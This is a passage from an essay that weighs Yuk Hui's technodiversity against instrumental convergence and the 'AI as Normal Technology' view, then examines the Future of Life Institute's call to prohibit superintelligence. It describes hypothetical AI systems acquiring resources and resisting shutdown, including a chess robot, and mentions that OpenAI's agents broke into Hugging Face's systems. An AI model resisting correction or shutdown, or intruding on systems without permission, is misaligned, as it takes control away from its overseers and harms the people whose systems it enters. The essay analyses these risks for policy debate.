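Instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with different goals would pursue many of the same means, directly challenges technodiversity. Suppose designers in one country build a superintelligence to promote harmony within families, and designers in another build one to sell advertising. The two systems would start from different ideas of a good life, but both would have a reason to acquire chips and electricity and to avoid being switched off. Hui expects different aims to produce different technologies, but if instrumental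 convergence is right, machines that are powerful enough may behave in dangerously similar ways despite their different aims.

The chess robot example also shows the limits of Hui's proposal to suspend stereotypes, because someone could stop imagining machines as rivals and still have to deal with one that resists being turned off. To resist, the robot only has to choose actions by how well they serve its goal. It does not resemble a person, and it does not need to fear death or want revenge.

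The argument from instrumental convergence applies much less to modest systems. Taking over a power station would do little to help a program translate one page and then stop. Designers might also build a machine that accepts correction as part of its goal, and a tradition that values deference could give them a good reason to try. Like designers anywhere else, they would still face the technical problem of making the machine actually have that goal. Instrumental convergence therefore gives societies with different aims a shared reason to be careful if any of them builds superintelligence, but it doesn't show that every society will build it.

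### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They disagree that the most capable machine will determine everything, which is the impression both the competition argument and the forecasts can give.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster and more efficient so that patients benefit. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them had earlier written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a similar view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species.

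They call the rival view technological determinism, and note that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share it with the heads of AI companies. Both groups assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so they argue only about whether to build it.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, Hui's position is stronger. Institutions differ from country to country, so people could use the same model in very different ways. Communities would also have longer to decide what to do with it. This would allow diversity in how people use AI, but Hui also wants diversity in what they build.

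But institutions slow some effects of AI more than others. A hospital can refuse a new drug until someone has tested it, but Hugging Face had no chance to refuse when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The more harm AI can do without anyone's permission, the less protection slow institutions give, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues emphasize making societies resilient so strongly.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

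Many Amish communities in the United States do not allow their members to own cars. They have kept their way of life in a country full of cars, which shows that a group can refuse a technology its neighbours use. But they have to share the roads, and drivers sometimes hit their buggies.

A society that refused superintelligence would be in a similar position but could face far greater danger. Its refusal would not bind anyone else, and a single developer elsewhere could endanger it. If superintelligence would close off every other path, keeping many paths open may require one rule that holds everywhere. This is awkward for Hui, who told Gardels that the world needs fragmentation.

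Whether such a rule would last depends on what governments want. Suppose two countries can each either build a superintelligence or wait. The table gives invented scores for how a government might rate each outcome.

| Outcome | Score if it mainly fears losing control | Score if it mainly wants to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries wait | 10 | 10 |
| It builds and the other waits | 6 | 12 |
| Both countries build | 2 | 2 |
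| It waits and the other builds | 0 | 0 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other country waits. Waiting is then worth 10*q* to either kind of government. For the fearful government, building is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 4*q*, so it should wait whenever *q* is above one third. Inspections could be enough to persuade it to wait if they made the other country's promise believable. For the ambitious government, building is worth 12*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 10*q*, which is always 2 points more than waiting. It will build whatever it expects the other country to do, unless the rule reduces its payoff from building by more than 2 points.

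A shared rule is much easier to keep if governments believe that even the winner of a race to superintelligence would lose control of it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to spread that belief by publishing a statement. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

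The Statement's signatories came from a wide range of backgrounds. Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and several evangelical leaders. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that more than 800 people signed at the start, including the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon counted over 50,000. Governments did not sign, so the Statement has moral weight but nobody to enforce it.

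This looks like the kind of agreement ethical pluralists hope for, because the signatories gave different reasons. Stuart Russell said the statement was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Prince Harry said AI should serve humanity and not replace it. The actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" for superintelligence.

Their reasons could lead them to different positions if the conditions were ever met. Bengio spoke of what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to regard it as a destination they could eventually reach. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. If scientists solved the safety problem and the public approved, Bengio could consistently support lifting the prohibition, but Moore would still have reason to oppose lifting it.

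Hui would also have reasons to hesitate. The Statement asks people to suspend one kind of AI development, and he argued against suspension in 2023. It also draws on the fear of a catastrophic end. Yet Hardin says many of its supporters favour controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, which is close to Hui's culture of prosthesis. To protect the kind of technology he describes in his first proposal, Hui would have to give up part of that proposal.

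The prohibition would also need a more exact limit. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but the danger might begin earlier. If AI that can replace human researchers leads quickly to superintelligence, as Lifland and colleagues fear, a rule that covered only superintelligence would come too late. An earlier limit would cover systems many companies want to sell, and would be harder to agree on.

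The requirement for public support raises a question Hui would recognise about whose support counts. The institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which goes further than the poll question. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the institute had asked "humanity" and that humanity found the race unacceptable, but the poll covered only the United States.

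If "the public" means Americans, a majority in one country could approve superintelligence for everyone, including communities in the Amazon that nobody had polled. If every community had to agree, a single refusal could keep the prohibition in force permanently. Moore might welcome that, but it would also deny superintelligence to people who hoped a safe version would cure their diseases.
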